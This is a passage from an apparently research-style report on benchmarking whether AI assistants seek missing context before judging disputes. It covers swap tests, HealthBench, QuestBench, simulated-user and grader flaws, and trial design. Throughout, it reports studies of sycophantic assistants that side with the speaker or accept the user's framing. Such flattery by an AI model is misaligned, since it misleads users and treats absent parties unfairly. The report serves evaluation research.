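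To catch this, developers should also run the swap test on complete accounts, where the assistant has enough information to judge, and count a missing verdict as a failure. Suppose exactly one party is at fault in each dispute. Four kinds of assistant would then score as follows:

| Assistant | Clears both sides | Right verdicts on complete accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the speaker | 100% | 50% |
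| Always blames the speaker | 0% | 50% |
| Always refuses to judge | 0% | 0% |
| Judges well | Near 0% | Near 100% |

An assistant that refuses, one that blames every speaker and one that judges well would all get the top mark in the second column, but their marks in the last column would differ. When an account is incomplete, the assistant may be right to withhold a firm verdict, but it should still ask a useful question or state what its verdict depends on.

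### HealthBench, QuestBench and newer tests

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, with marking schemes written by physicians. One of its seven themes is *context-seeking*, which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as noticing when key information is missing and seeking the most informative context. A 2025 survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, reported that models were still unreliable at this.

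The newer scores don't show clearly whether context-seeking has improved. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 led with 62 to 63% of the available points, and two other models were statistically tied with them. Claude Fable 5 scored 59%.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). Vellum, an AI software company, lists scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's earlier *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 43.7% for answers written by physicians. These overall scores also measure qualities such as accuracy and clear communication, so a model could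 score higher without asking better questions.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Physicians who compared answers found that older models and other physicians failed to seek necessary context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did, though OpenAI gave no rates. Both versions of HealthBench grade only the next reply in a conversation, so they can reward a good question but can't show whether the model would use the user's answer well.

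*QuestBench* (2025) tests whether a model can choose the one question that would make a problem solvable. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 98% of maths problems written as equations, but only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. Huang and colleagues extended this approach to problems with up to four missing facts. They found that current models had nearly mastered the simpler maths problems, so they wrote harder ones.

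On the logic problems, models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many were missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified the right pair more than 40% of the time. In conversation, they often stopped asking too soon. An assistant with this fault might learn about the partner's £4,000 loan and give a verdict without asking whether it was due for repayment.

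A poor first question did little harm if the model followed it with a good one. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of collecting enough facts was then within five percentage points of the chance after a good first question. A test should therefore let the conversation continue rather than mark only the first question. Models in the logic test had to say how many facts were missing, which probably made the gaps easier to notice than in VagueBench, where models rarely asked questions.

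### Why a good score can mislead

Simulated users often make a test too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real people, and that the simulated users gave more positive feedback. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared simulated replies with what real people had written at the same point in a conversation. When the assistant challenged the user's position, one GPT-based simulator's level of pushback changed far less than real people's did. The simulator also corrected the position it was supposed to hold.

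A simulated user with this fault might concede that the £4,000 withdrawal wasn't theft, and the assistant would get the credit. In the study, instructions that limited what the simulator knew made it more realistic. Developers should tell the simulated user only what a real user in that situation would know, not the correct verdict.

Language models that grade conversations can miss the same facts the assistant missed. A grader given only the £4,000 message could approve a verdict of theft for the same reason the assistant reached it. Developers should give the grader the full record and a list of the material facts. They can also test the grader on conversations with planted mistakes, such as one in which the assistant is told about March and ignores it.

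A grader that worked well on older models may do worse on newer ones. ELEPHANT also uses GPT-4o to grade longer replies, for example on whether they accept the user's framing of events. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the majority view of three human experts at least 83% of the time. When Klem and Peters checked it on newer models' replies, it matched the view shared by two human graders only 64 to 73% of the time. GPT-4o marked 52% of these replies as accepting the user's framing, while the human graders marked 30%. Klem and Peters' swap-test results don't have this problem, because the models answered with codes that needed no grader.

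Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), all four models agreed on only 70.3% of 300 conversations. The three graders in HealthBench-Psych ranked the 20 models almost identically but differed in how generously they scored them. This suggests that comparing two assistants may be more reliable than relying on either one's score, though graders that agree can still all overlook the same omission.

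Some disputes have no agreed answer. People who read the full £4,000 record might all reject theft but disagree about whether the partner should have waited until after Friday's rent. Developers should ask several people to judge each record, and mark verdicts right or wrong only where a clear majority agrees. In other cases, they can still check whether the assistant found the important facts and treated both parties consistently.

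Disagreement between people also makes a grader harder to validate. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human graders, found that a model giving random answers could pass when people hardly agreed.

Satisfaction ratings have a different problem. The *Science* experiments on sycophancy found that people tend to prefer verdicts in their favour. But a test that penalises all warmth would be no better. *FIGS* (2026) used cold replies designed to do well on ELEPHANT's measures of single replies. They passed, but most failed a separate check for appropriate emotional support.

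### What a trial with real users should measure

A trial could randomly assign consenting users to an assistant that asks before giving a verdict or one that answers first and states its assumptions. It should measure:

- how often users mention a fact that weakens their own case, and whether they do so before or after hearing a verdict
- how long the conversation takes, how much users have to type and how many leave
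- whether users feel accused or disbelieved, especially those who report mistreatment
- what users do in the following weeks, including whether they confront the other person and later regret it
- whether the other party, if willing to take part, thinks the verdict considered their side

The results should include people who leave early. Otherwise, an assistant could look better just by driving away impatient users. If both parties to a dispute agree to take part, each can talk to the assistant separately, which makes the trial a swap test with real accounts. These pairs will probably be on better terms than most people in a dispute, so the results may be too optimistic.

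The trial would have to be large. With the earlier scores for the £4,000 case, asking first became the better policy if an early verdict made users about seven percentage points less likely to mention the agreement. Suppose half of the users who have a fact like this would mention it if asked before the verdict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point drop at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 800 such users in each group. If only 30% of all users had such a fact, each group would need about 2,700 people.

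Researchers would also have to find out which users had left out a fact. They could ask in a confidential survey afterwards, but someone who hid a fact from the assistant might hide it again. They could instead give users invented disputes, like those suggested earlier for building simulated users, so that they know every fact from the start. But people may be more willing to admit an awkward fact in an invented dispute than in a quarrel with their own business partner.
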